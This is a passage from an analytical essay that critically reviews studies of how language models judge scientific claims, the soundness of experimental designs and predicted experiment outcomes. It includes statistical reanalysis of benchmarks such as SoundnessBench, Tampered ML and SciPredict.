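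Average accuracy on REASONS rose from 0.83 with only the claim to 0.91 with experiments and 0.90 with outcomes. GPT-4o rose from 0.79 to 0.98 with experiments, and to 0.99 with only half of them. The four models that accepted more REASONS claims when shown experiments are the same four that lost accuracy on *Matter-of-Fact*, while GPT-5.1 stayed at 0.84. A growing tendency to answer "feasible" would produce this pattern. The sizes of the changes fit that explanation less well. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost the most accuracy on *Matter-of-Fact* but gained only four points on REASONS, although it started at 0.87 and had less room to rise.

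Some of the gain may be real, because a description of the supporting experiment could help a model recognise a valid claim. When given outcomes, GPT-5.1 accepted more REASONS claims (0.92 against 0.84) but probably fewer *Matter-of-Fact* claims, which a general tendency to answer "feasible" wouldn't explain. REASONS would need false counterparts to its claims to separate this tendency from real use of the evidence.

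Some REASONS items aren't feasibility claims. *Abstention vs. Hallucination* gives an example from a computer-vision paper, a sentence that describes the layers of the paper's network and cites earlier work on sharpening images. "Infeasible" would be a strange answer to a description of what somebody built. The dataset's ground truth is the cited paper, and nobody checked whether that paper supports the sentence.

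### Did the summaries leave out the deciding detail?

When given outcomes, the five models scored between 0.64 and 0.66 on *Matter-of-Fact*, with the same range for both kinds of evidence. In the earlier test by Jansen and colleagues, two strong models given the whole source paper scored 0.96 and 1.00. One possible reason for the gap is that the summaries left out the facts that decide the claims.

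This is plausible because the extraction prompt called for the direction of each result but not for numbers. Suppose a paper reports that a battery's resistance rises by 5% as it ages, and the figure in the false claim is 15%. The summary "resistance rises with age" fits both.

Removing half of the outcomes also didn't lower average accuracy, which was 0.66 with half of them, 0.66 with all of them and 0.65 with none. If the outcomes usually contained the deciding fact and the models used it, accuracy should have risen steadily with more outcomes. By the d′ formula, GPT-5.1's discrimination fell from about 1.3 with only the claim to about 0.9 with all the outcomes. The instruction to judge from the evidence could cause this drop if the summaries often didn't settle the claim. A model that guessed on every unsettled claim would have an accuracy of 0.66 if the summaries settled about a third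 of the claims.

Several things count against this explanation. The extracting model was given each claim when it chose the results, and the published audit examples all kept the main evidence. If missing details set the limit at 0.66, the five models should also mostly fail on the same claims, and their similar scores don't show that they did. *EviDial* (2026), a study of models that predict depression, reports three models that each got 52 of 87 cases right but had only 42 correct cases in common.

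The comparison with whole papers is also only suggestive, because it involves different models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did not receive the full papers in this study, and some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, read long papers badly. The prompts and the selection of claims also differed.

Mohammadi and colleagues left out the full text to avoid trivial matching between claim and paper. That is a fair reason not to use it as the main condition, but the study still needs it as a control. If the same five models scored about 0.95 on the same claims with the whole paper, the summaries would explain the low scores, whereas if they stayed near 0.66, the problem would be in the models. An easier check would use the qualitative and quantitative labels already in *Matter-of-Fact*. If the summaries mainly lost numbers, adding outcomes should raise scores more on qualitative claims than on quantitative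 ones. The comparison should use that gain rather than the final score, because the models Jansen and colleagues tested were already 11 to 19 points worse on quantitative claims.

### How much of this could be chance?

An accuracy of 0.65 on 615 claims has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 615), or about 0.02. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models are scored on the same items, the standard error of the difference is usually about as large as that of one score. This is also a reasonable guide for one model under two conditions, so differences of less than about four points could easily be chance.

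By that standard, the drops with experiments are clear for Gemini-2.5-Pro (14 points), Grok (8) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (7), and likely for GPT-4o (5). Of the changes with outcomes, only GPT-4o's four-point gain comes close to meeting the standard. The standard error of a single MCC is about 0.04 at this sample size, so most of the MCC changes with outcomes are also small enough to be noise.

The true margins may be wider, because many claims can come from the same paper and their errors may be related. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, notes that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for related observations. If they tripled here, only Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop would be distinguishable from chance on its own. The increase is probably smaller, because when a description makes a model accept both the true and the false claim in a pair, the model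 gets one right and one wrong, and these partly cancel out.

The table also gives the spread across five runs, which is 0.03 or 0.04 for the claim-only condition on *Matter-of-Fact*. That is too large for five passes over the same 615 items, which is how the caption describes the runs. Nothing is removed from the prompt in this condition, so the passes should differ only through randomness in the answers, and independent randomness of that kind can't produce a spread much above 0.02. One possibility is that each run covered a different fifth of the claims. Scores on batches of 123 would vary by about 0.04, and the average over all five would still have an error of about 0.02.

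A second oddity is that macro-F1 is two or three points higher than accuracy in four of the conditions with half of the evidence, which can't happen when a model gives every item one of two labels. Some answers may have contained no valid verdict and been counted as errors in one measure but not the other. All four conditions include outcomes, so this doesn't directly affect the results for descriptions alone, but it makes small differences between half and full evidence hard to trust.

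### Which findings hold up

The paper's best-supported finding is that a model can be less accurate with experiment descriptions that omit results than with no evidence. On *Matter-of-Fact*, this held for four of the five models, which accepted many more infeasible claims when given the descriptions. The same four models did 9 to 13 points better with outcomes than with descriptions. GPT-5.1 did four points better with descriptions than with outcomes, and outcomes had no advantage on REASONS.

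The results don't establish that models judge claims more accurately when they see outcomes than when they rely on what they already know. Seeing outcomes changed many verdicts and made the models less lenient, but the average gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues also conclude that extra evidence can interfere with a model's judgement, because adding experiments to outcomes sometimes lowered the score. The average differences are not good evidence of this. With all of the evidence shown, the difference is 0.2 points. With half shown, it is 1.6 points, but three of the four conditions with impossible macro-F1 scores combine experiments with outcomes.

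The case that models do worse with half of the descriptions than with all of them is somewhat stronger. All five models scored two to five points lower with half. But they judged the same claims, so the five results aren't independent, and Grok's MCC was higher with half.

The three proposed causes (matching on topic, failing to check relevance and overcommitting to fragments) remain possible. A lower threshold for answering "feasible" explains much of the pattern without any of them, though under some assumptions Gemini-2.5-Pro also became much worse at telling feasible claims from infeasible ones.

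## Can models spot a flawed experiment before it is run?

Judging whether an experiment is well designed is different from predicting its result. The germanium study refuted the claim it tested, but it was a sound test because the researchers varied the germanium content and measured the transition temperature directly. Scientists can also design a poor test of a true hypothesis. If the furnace temperature had changed from sample to sample along with the germanium content, nobody could have attributed a higher transition temperature to the germanium, even if germanium did raise it.

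An AI agent that plans its own research has to judge experimental designs as well as claims, because a badly designed experiment wastes money even when the hypothesis is right. Several models got worse at judging claims when they were given descriptions of experiments without the results, but those descriptions are the right evidence for judging a design.

### How SoundnessBench works

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on 1,099 machine-learning proposals. The team, which is different from the one behind *SciClaimEval*, reconstructed the proposals from 2022–2026 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews.

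ICLR's reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They labeled proposals "high soundness" if the average score was 3 or more (641 proposals) and "low soundness" if it was 2 or less (458), and dropped the rest. One low-soundness proposal, with a score of 1.0, would test a new component for neural networks only on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits.

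Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a proposal from each paper, made up of the hypothesis and the planned experiments, staying close to the original wording. It was told to leave out measured values, phrases such as "we show" or "outperforms", and any hint of whether the hypothesis had held up. GPT-5.4 then split each proposal into single factual claims. For each claim, a keyword search found three passages in the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether they supported it. A proposal passed if at least 70% of its claims had support, and about two-thirds of the proposals passed.

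This procedure catches invented details but not missing ones. If the extraction left out a control that the paper contained, every remaining claim could still pass. Two people also inspected a small sample. They considered the label defensible in 84.6% of their checks and found no leaked results in 92.3%, so a few proposals probably still hint at the outcome.

### What a stricter prompt changed

Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, had to explain their reasoning and answer "low" or "high". With a standard prompt, they approved an average of 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. The averages fell to 19.9% and 36.1% with a strict prompt that told the models to default to "low" and to prefer it whenever information was incomplete.

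Balanced accuracy hardly changed. It was (26.0 + 91.8) / 2, or about 59%, with the standard prompt and (80.1 + 36.1) / 2, or about 58%, with the strict one. Guessing would score 50%. The strict prompt shifted the threshold a long way but didn't make the average model better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Strict instructions had a similar effect in claim verification.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 proposals, of which 300 are sound. At the average rates, a model given the standard prompt would approve 275 sound proposals and 518 unsound ones. With the strict prompt, it would approve 108 sound proposals and 139 unsound ones. The share of approved proposals that are sound would rise from 35% to 44%, but the model would reject nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

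The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below shows the result with the standard prompt, then with the strict one. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Low-soundness approved | High-soundness approved | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 0% | 74.6% → 0% | 70% → 50% | 1.0 → undefined |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% → 27.8% | 97.2% → 66.4% | 63% → 69% | 1.3 → 1.0 |
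| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% → 5.6% | 94.8% → 18.8% | 66% → 57% | 1.3 → 0.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.3% → 23.6% | 98.1% → 60.4% | 59% → 68% | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% → 12.9% | 98.9% → 25.0% | 52% → 56% | 0.7 → 0.5 |

The strict prompt raised balanced accuracy by 7 points for Opus and 10 for Gemini-3-Flash. Their discrimination (d′) didn't improve, but they had been so lenient under the standard prompt that a higher threshold was bound to help. In the ten models where d′ could be measured under both prompts, d′ fell or stayed about the same. GPT-5.4 had the best balanced accuracy under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict one. A short extract always leaves something out, so a model that took the instruction about incomplete information literally would reject every proposal.

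The standard prompt may also cause some of the leniency. It describes low-soundness work as having weak metrics, no controls or "fundamental flaws", but doesn't explain that a score of 2, which means "fair" on ICLR's scale, also counts as low. On one low-soundness proposal, GPT-5.4 listed several weaknesses and then reasoned that, with only two options, the plan was closer to "high". Solved examples would have shown the models the cutoff between low and high, but Ho and colleagues tested only the two prompts.

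### Memory, size and length

The models may have read some of these papers, or their public reviews, during training, so the researchers looked separately at submissions to ICLR 2026, using only models whose documented training cutoffs came before those papers. These models approved 77.5% of the low-soundness proposals, compared with 73.9% on the full set. Masking the names of methods and frameworks changed the averages by about one point. Memory is also unlikely to explain the leniency because a model that remembered the reviews should have rejected more of the weak proposals.

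Larger models were more lenient, but they were also better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Between the Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 35 billion parameters, approval of low-soundness proposals rose from 69.0% to 80.8%, and Ho and colleagues conclude that larger models become more permissive. Approval of high-soundness proposals rose further, from 71.8% to 92.8%. The smallest model could barely tell the two kinds apart (d′ of about 0.1), while the 35-billion model reached 0.6 and the 122-billion model 0.7. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made almost no difference with the standard prompt.

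Classifying the proposals by length alone gives a balanced accuracy of 61%, slightly above the models' average of 59%. The length rule had an advantage, because the researchers set its cut-off midway between the average lengths of the two groups, which requires knowing the labels. GPT-5.4 did clearly better than the length rule, but several of the twelve models did worse.

### Does a literature search help?

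*ScholarEval* (2025) introduced a system that judges research ideas against published work. It extracts each method in a proposal, searches for earlier papers on it, summarises what they found and gives the method a soundness score from 0 to 10. Ho and colleagues averaged these scores for each proposal and approved the proposals above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 5 or 6, the system approved every proposal. The table covers 350 proposals for which the search found literature on every method. Of these, 247 are high-soundness.

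| Judge | Low-soundness approved | High-soundness approved | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval, cut-off 8 | 66.0% | 73.3% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| Standard prompt | 93.2% | 98.0% | 47.5% | 52.4% |
| Strict prompt | 9.7% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 58.3% |

ScholarEval does better than direct prompting by macro-F1, which fits Ho and colleagues' description of it as modestly better, but the strict prompt ranks first by balanced accuracy. The strict prompt does worse on macro-F1 because most of these proposals are high-soundness and it rejected nearly three-quarters of them. ScholarEval's balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the researchers compared several cut-offs on the same proposals, which favours ScholarEval. These results are not good evidence that searching the literature helped distinguish sound proposals from flawed ones.

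### Were the reviewers scoring success?

ICLR's reviewers read complete papers, so a paper's results may have raised or lowered its soundness score. If so, the models would lose marks for failing to guess results they never saw.

Knowing a trial's result can change how reviewers judge its methods. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals each received one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the trial had found an effect. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers gave the identical methods sections an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other. They also found about half as many errors in the positive version.

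To check their labels, Ho and colleagues had 12 experts judge 327 of the proposals from the proposal alone. The paper's totals imply these counts.

| | Experts: low | Experts: high |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: low | 191 | 17 |
| Reviewers: high | 50 | 69 |

The experts and the reviewers agreed on 260 proposals, or 80%, where chance would give about 56%. The experts confirmed 92% of the reviewers' low labels, so most of the weak proposals have faults that a person can see before any results exist. With the standard prompt, the models approved an average of 63.3% of the low-soundness proposals among these 260, compared with 74.0% when disputed proposals are included. Disputed labels therefore account for part of the models' apparent leniency, but most of it remains.

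The high labels are less reliable, because the experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had rated highly. The reviewers may have given higher scores because the results were good, as the objection predicts, or the extraction may have dropped details that had reassured them. Either way, some of the rejections under the strict prompt were probably reasonable. But the prompt still made the models reject far too many proposals, including 67% of those that both reviewers and experts rated highly and 61% of the proposals whose papers ICLR had selected for a talk or a spotlight.

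Ho and colleagues didn't measure how well people perform the task. The experts are right by definition on the 260 proposals where they agreed with the reviewers, so the models' scores there can't be compared with theirs. Scoring the experts against the reviewers on all 327 proposals gives a rough human level. The experts approved 58% of the high-soundness proposals and 8% of the low-soundness ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The best models reached about 70% on the full benchmark, but that gap is within the margin of error and the two sets of proposals differ. The models differ much more clearly from the experts in how readily they approve proposals. The experts approved 26% of the 327, whereas a model with the average approval rates under the standard prompt would approve about 80%.

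*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, estimates human performance on a related task, comparing research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the benchmark uses 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently and clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models at 60%, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance. However, the ratings also covered the choice of problem, so a model that judges designs well could still score lower because it has different research priorities.

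### Planted flaws

Evaluators who plant a flaw in a design know what is wrong with it and don't need to rely on a reviewer's score. Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 high-soundness proposals with ones from another field, so that the experiments no longer tested the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the original proposals and 1% of the altered ones, so it evidently takes the design into account and can reject a bad one.

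Such mismatches are obvious, though. Because models approve so many naturally weak proposals, Ho and colleagues infer that models also miss subtler flaws, but they planted none to test this. They leave missing baselines and data leakage (test-set information slipping into training) to a later version. They also report this experiment for only one model, the strictest of the twelve.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) tested subtler flaws, planted in experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced one flaw into each experiment, typically by changing about 2% of a 1,050-word proposal. The most common flaw, at 20.5%, was a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the factor under study, like the furnace temperature in the germanium example. After automatic checks, the researchers removed the pairs of original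 and flawed proposals that a panel of models had already solved, which left 1,858 pairs.

A model saw the original and altered designs together and chose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the designs shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined to answer at least once on 7.8% of pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Order strongly affected some models' choices. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

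A research agent rarely has a matched alternative to compare with a proposal, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal alone from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the original above the altered version in only 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Leniency can't explain this weakness in telling the designs apart, because a judge that scores every proposal generously can still give the sound version the higher score.

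These scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because the researchers removed the easy pairs and some of the planted flaws aren't real flaws. People with graduate training in the field checked 210 pairs, and from their verdicts the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. If the other 14% have no right answer, even a perfect judge would score only about 93% in the scoring test. The checkers knew that each pair contained an altered design, so their verdicts can't serve as a human baseline.

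### Noticing a flaw and excusing it

One low-soundness proposal in *SoundnessBench* describes FreeLM, a small language model intended to handle many tasks without separate training for each. The first experiment compares FreeLM with GPT-3 on several language tests, including MRPC and RTE, and the proposal describes this comparison as "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task. But a later experiment removes MRPC and RTE from FreeLM's training data, which shows that FreeLM would train on tasks used in the first experiment. ICLR's reviewers objected to this as unfair. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the later experiment as particularly strong and approved the proposal. GPT-5.4 raised general concerns about fairness but also approved it.

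In another case, a proposal promised more efficient speech processing but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed this out but still answered "high", while Opus 4.6 suggested that the measurements might be implicit.

Ebadian and colleagues found the same habit when they read the models' reasoning on *Tampered ML*. Models often named the planted problem and then excused it as standard practice, or treated the altered version's extra detail as a sign of rigour. Telling a model that one design contained a flaw improved its accuracy, and naming the type of flaw helped more. Giving it separate reviews of each design, with the criticisms sorted by severity, also helped without revealing the tampering. This suggests that a judge may benefit more from ranking a proposal's weaknesses than from being told to be strict. The gains may be overstated, because the researchers measured them on pairs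 that at least one of three leading models had failed, and models would tend to do better on a second attempt at those pairs anyway.

### Errors in finished papers

Other recent tests plant errors in complete papers, where the judge can see the results as well as the design. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that its system, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, mentioned the planted error in 27% of 115 papers, more than any rival it tested. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, but from a single case, in which every model found a real instance of data leakage in a published paper on gesture recognition. Difficulty also depends on which model plants the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

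In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any system, and all the systems together caught 93. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which 607 human reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors planted in reports of clinical trials. The errors in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, which matters because GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and a reviewer can catch many errors by objecting to everything.

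All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Omissions matter for proposals too, since the reviewers of the speech-processing paper complained about missing comparisons and analyses. GPT-5.4 succeeded with mismatched datasets, but those are visible in the text, so this is weak evidence that it would notice when a plan lacks a control.

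## Do models know when the evidence cannot settle a claim?

A judge that overlooks a missing control may also overlook missing evidence. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, a judge should express doubt, but most of the tests so far gave models no way to do so.

### What a yes-or-no verdict hides

Suppose a judge must answer "feasible" or "infeasible" to the claim that a fluorinated additive lets a lithium-ion battery cycle stably at 5 volts. The judge may have no information about the additive and guess. It may have results from ten experiments, half of which succeeded. Or it may have evidence that the additive works for 100 cycles but fails before 1,000, so the answer depends on what "stably" means. The verdict could be the same in all three cases, but researchers would want to know the reason for it because each case calls for a different next step. A judge with no information should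 read more, and one with conflicting results should find out how the experiments differed. In the third case, the claim should be rewritten to specify the number of cycles before anyone judges it.

A judge could reasonably answer 50% in all of these situations, so the probability shows that it is in doubt but not why. An evaluator can learn more by showing the judge one more result. That result should usually change the probability more if the judge knew little about the claim than if it had already seen ten conflicting experiments, because the conflict suggests that such experiments are unreliable.

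### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that the judge gives to claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is feasible and 0 if it isn't. For N claims,

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. The three judges below each assess ten claims and get seven right. If a judge calls a claim infeasible with 90% confidence, that means a 10% probability that the claim is feasible.

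| Stated confidence | Correct verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 95% on four, 50% on six | 4 of 4, and 3 of 6 by guessing | 0.15 |

Accuracy is 70% in every row. The judge that is always 90% confident scores no better than one that is always 50% confident. The judge in the last row scores best because its confidence is higher on the claims it can judge than on those it can't.

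A judge can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If it estimates that a claim is true with probability q but outputs p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

### Predicting 405 experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models can predict the results of experiments and recognise which results they can't predict. Specialists wrote 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, so that the models would not have read the results in training. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had no web search.

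Each task describes an experiment and its measurements, and the model must predict the outcome. In one task, the question is how far the output of an on-chip lithium niobate light modulator drifts in 16 minutes. Any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct. A physicist might well expect some drift, but probably could not calculate the amount from theory alone.

The models were right on 14% to 26% of the tasks, and human experts on about 20%. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A written answer counts as right only if it meets every point on a list, and the list for one task about fear in mice has seven points. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 38% on the written questions instead of 22%.

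The multiple-choice results are less impressive than they look. With three or four options, guessing should score 25% to 33%, or somewhat less if some questions have more than one correct option. The experts scored 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 36%. Nearly all the models did worse when the researchers asked the same questions without options.

### Did the experts know what they could predict?

Sehwag and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 5, including confidence in the answer and how well the outcome could be predicted without running the experiment. They call the second rating "feasibility", but "predictability" is clearer because the rating is about the question, not about whether a claim could be true. They report that the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near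 20% whatever ratings they gave. This suggests that the models, unlike the experts, can't tell which outcomes they are able to predict.

The difference is smaller in the detailed results. The table gives accuracy without background knowledge, calculated from the published results for low ratings (1 or 2) and high ratings (4 or 5).

| | Low confidence | High confidence | Low predictability | High predictability |
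|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 29% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 24% | 9% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 27% | 20% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost never used | 25% | 20% | 28% |

GPT-5.2's confidence was about as informative as the experts'. This may be partly because it gave much lower confidence to numerical questions, which are harder, than to the others. Other models' confidence was far less informative. Qwen3-235B gave its highest confidence rating to 312 of its answers, and only 17% of those were right.

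The experts clearly do better only on the predictability ratings. They gave the top rating to 49 tasks and got 37 of them right (76%), or 39 (80%) after reading background material. They got two right of the 65 tasks they rated least predictable. The difference in accuracy between the two groups of tasks is much too large to be chance.

Oddly, though, the same experts were right on only 6 of the 20 answers in which they had the most confidence. A person's confidence in an answer should normally predict whether it is right better than their view of how predictable the question is. It is also strange that they got only 10 of the 200 tasks with low predictability ratings right. Judging by the average ratings for each format, perhaps 70 of those tasks were multiple-choice, and guessing on them should have produced about 17 to 23 correct answers.

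Wrong options designed to look plausible could explain part of this. Some experts may also have known the outcome by the time they rated predictability, which comes last in a published sample of one expert's answers. The paper doesn't report whether or when the experts learned the results. The expert in the sample shows no sign of hindsight and justifies the rating from theory and earlier measurements.

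The experts' ratings reflect real differences between the tasks, since Opus 4.5 was right on 48% of the tasks they considered most predictable and 12% of those they considered least predictable. A cleaner test would have one expert rate each task and another answer it, so that the rating couldn't depend on what the answering expert knew.

### Who were the experts?

The percentages describing the group are consistent with 39 people, three-quarters of them with doctorates. The scores are consistent with one answer per task, with 82 of 405 correct before the background material and 85 after it. Each person would therefore have answered about ten tasks, and the data can't show how much two experts would differ on the same task.

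Sehwag and colleagues say they matched the tasks to each expert's active research area. But their table of assignments lists zoology among the specialties of people who answered questions on quantum physics, particle physics and organic chemistry. Poor matching would make the human score too low.

Access to the literature could make it too high. The sample expert predicted a ratio from gold-ion collisions by citing an earlier measurement from the same experiment, including the figure number. That expert had probably looked up the earlier paper, which the models couldn't do. The study doesn't mention any rule against experts searching the literature.

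The experts and models had similar overall scores but differed in where they succeeded. The experts were right on 13% of the tasks outside the 49 they considered most predictable, compared with about 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and 20% for Opus 4.5.

### What background knowledge added

The researchers also varied the background while keeping each task fixed, so this part of the study is a controlled-evidence test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

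| Background in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Chosen by experts | 27.3 | 27.3 | 22.8 |
| Written by the model | 25.4 | 25.1 | 19.0 |
| Both | 26.9 | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Chosen by experts, without facts the model already knew | 24.4 | 25.9 | 19.5 |

Background facts chosen by experts improved the scores of all 15 models, by about three points on average. But the models could already recall most of these facts. When the researchers turned the facts into questions, 12 of the models answered more than 90% correctly. When the researchers then removed the facts each model could recall, most models lost some or all of the improvement.

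Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating a known fact helps a model apply it. The chosen facts may also have hinted at the answer, because the people who chose them had read the results. For example, the background for the lithium niobate question includes the statement that instability has been one of the main challenges for such devices, which points towards a large drift. Asking experts who don't know the results to choose the background would show how much of the gain comes from hindsight.

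Background that the models wrote themselves lowered accuracy for at least eight of them and raised it for at least six. Over the 14 models with clear totals, accuracy fell by about half a point on average, and each model had only one run in this condition, so the paper's statement that such background "usually reduces accuracy" is too strong. It is safer to conclude that it didn't help. Good's result on free evidence doesn't imply a gain here, because a model that writes its own background gets no new evidence.

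### Predicting changes to machine-learning code

Newer models have done fairly well on a different kind of prediction. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to working solutions, then wrote the code and ran it. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes to analyse.

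Half of the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, but all had to be changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. Five models saw the task, the current code and score, the proposal and the exact code edit, and predicted the new score. To make results comparable across competitions, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes in that competition, so a change of 1 is typical in size.

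Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they lie exactly on a line. The last column below is calculated from the published R² and slope.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
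| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Using a simple bell-curve model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 rates highest in a pool would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. That would be useful to a laboratory that can't test every idea. But Opus 5.5's performance varied widely between competitions, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

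The 82% for direction should also be compared with the roughly 74% that a judge could score just by guessing each proposal's purpose. The models that proposed the changes moved the score in the intended direction about that often. In real use, every proposal would be an attempt at improvement, so the outcomes would probably be closer together and harder to tell apart, which would lower R².

### Do models underestimate large effects?

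Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate the size of changes. When a change improved the score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 units on average.

Any forecaster with incomplete information will appear to underestimate the changes that succeed. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a change is equally likely to add 2 units or nothing. Its best prediction is 1, which is half the actual gain when the change succeeds, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

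Someone choosing which experiments to run needs to make the comparison in reverse, from the predicted improvement to the actual one. Measured this way, the models overestimate. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 unit, the actual improvement should average about 0.8, and it is lower still for the other models. A user should therefore shrink the predictions a little rather than enlarge them.

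The same issue may affect comparisons with other fields. Bansal and colleagues contrast their result with *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which they cite as finding that models overestimate effects. The two findings need not conflict if one study started from the outcomes and the other from the predictions.

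### What the code and data added

The researchers also varied what the models saw. The three strongest models did worse when they saw only the proposal, without the code edit. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Only Opus 5.5 clearly improved, and only when comparing the proposal alone with the full set of information. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly changed.

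More reasoning also helped the stronger models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The two weaker models again changed little.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Each change had only one run, so chance variation in training could explain part of the outcome. No human made predictions for comparison. The models gave a single number with no range, so the study can't show whether they recognised which of their predictions were weak. For one change to the dog-breed solution, Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29 units, but it improved by 1.00. A range around that prediction would have shown users whether the model was unsure or overconfident.

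### Why the two studies don't show a trend

The results of about 20% in April and 82% in October measure different things, so the difference between them can't be read as an improvement. The 20% counts exact answers to questions with many possible outcomes, while the 82% counts correct predictions of which of two directions a score moved. An R² of 0.49 can't be compared with either figure because it is not a percentage of correct answers.

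The information given to the models differed just as much. Opus 5.5 saw the complete program and the edit, whereas a model predicting a chemistry experiment got a summary of a physical system that nobody fully understands. The Kaggle competitions are also old and public, so the models' training data may have included discussions of what worked in them, while the *SciPredict* papers were chosen for being new. No model was tested in both studies. Running Opus 5.5 on the *SciPredict* tasks would be a better test of progress, as long as its training data didn't include those papers.

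### Learning from past outcomes

Training on earlier results can improve predictions of this kind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas drawn from public rankings of language-processing methods. A model chose which idea in each pair had scored higher on a given benchmark. As in *Tampered ML*, a choice counted only if the model was right with the two ideas shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%.

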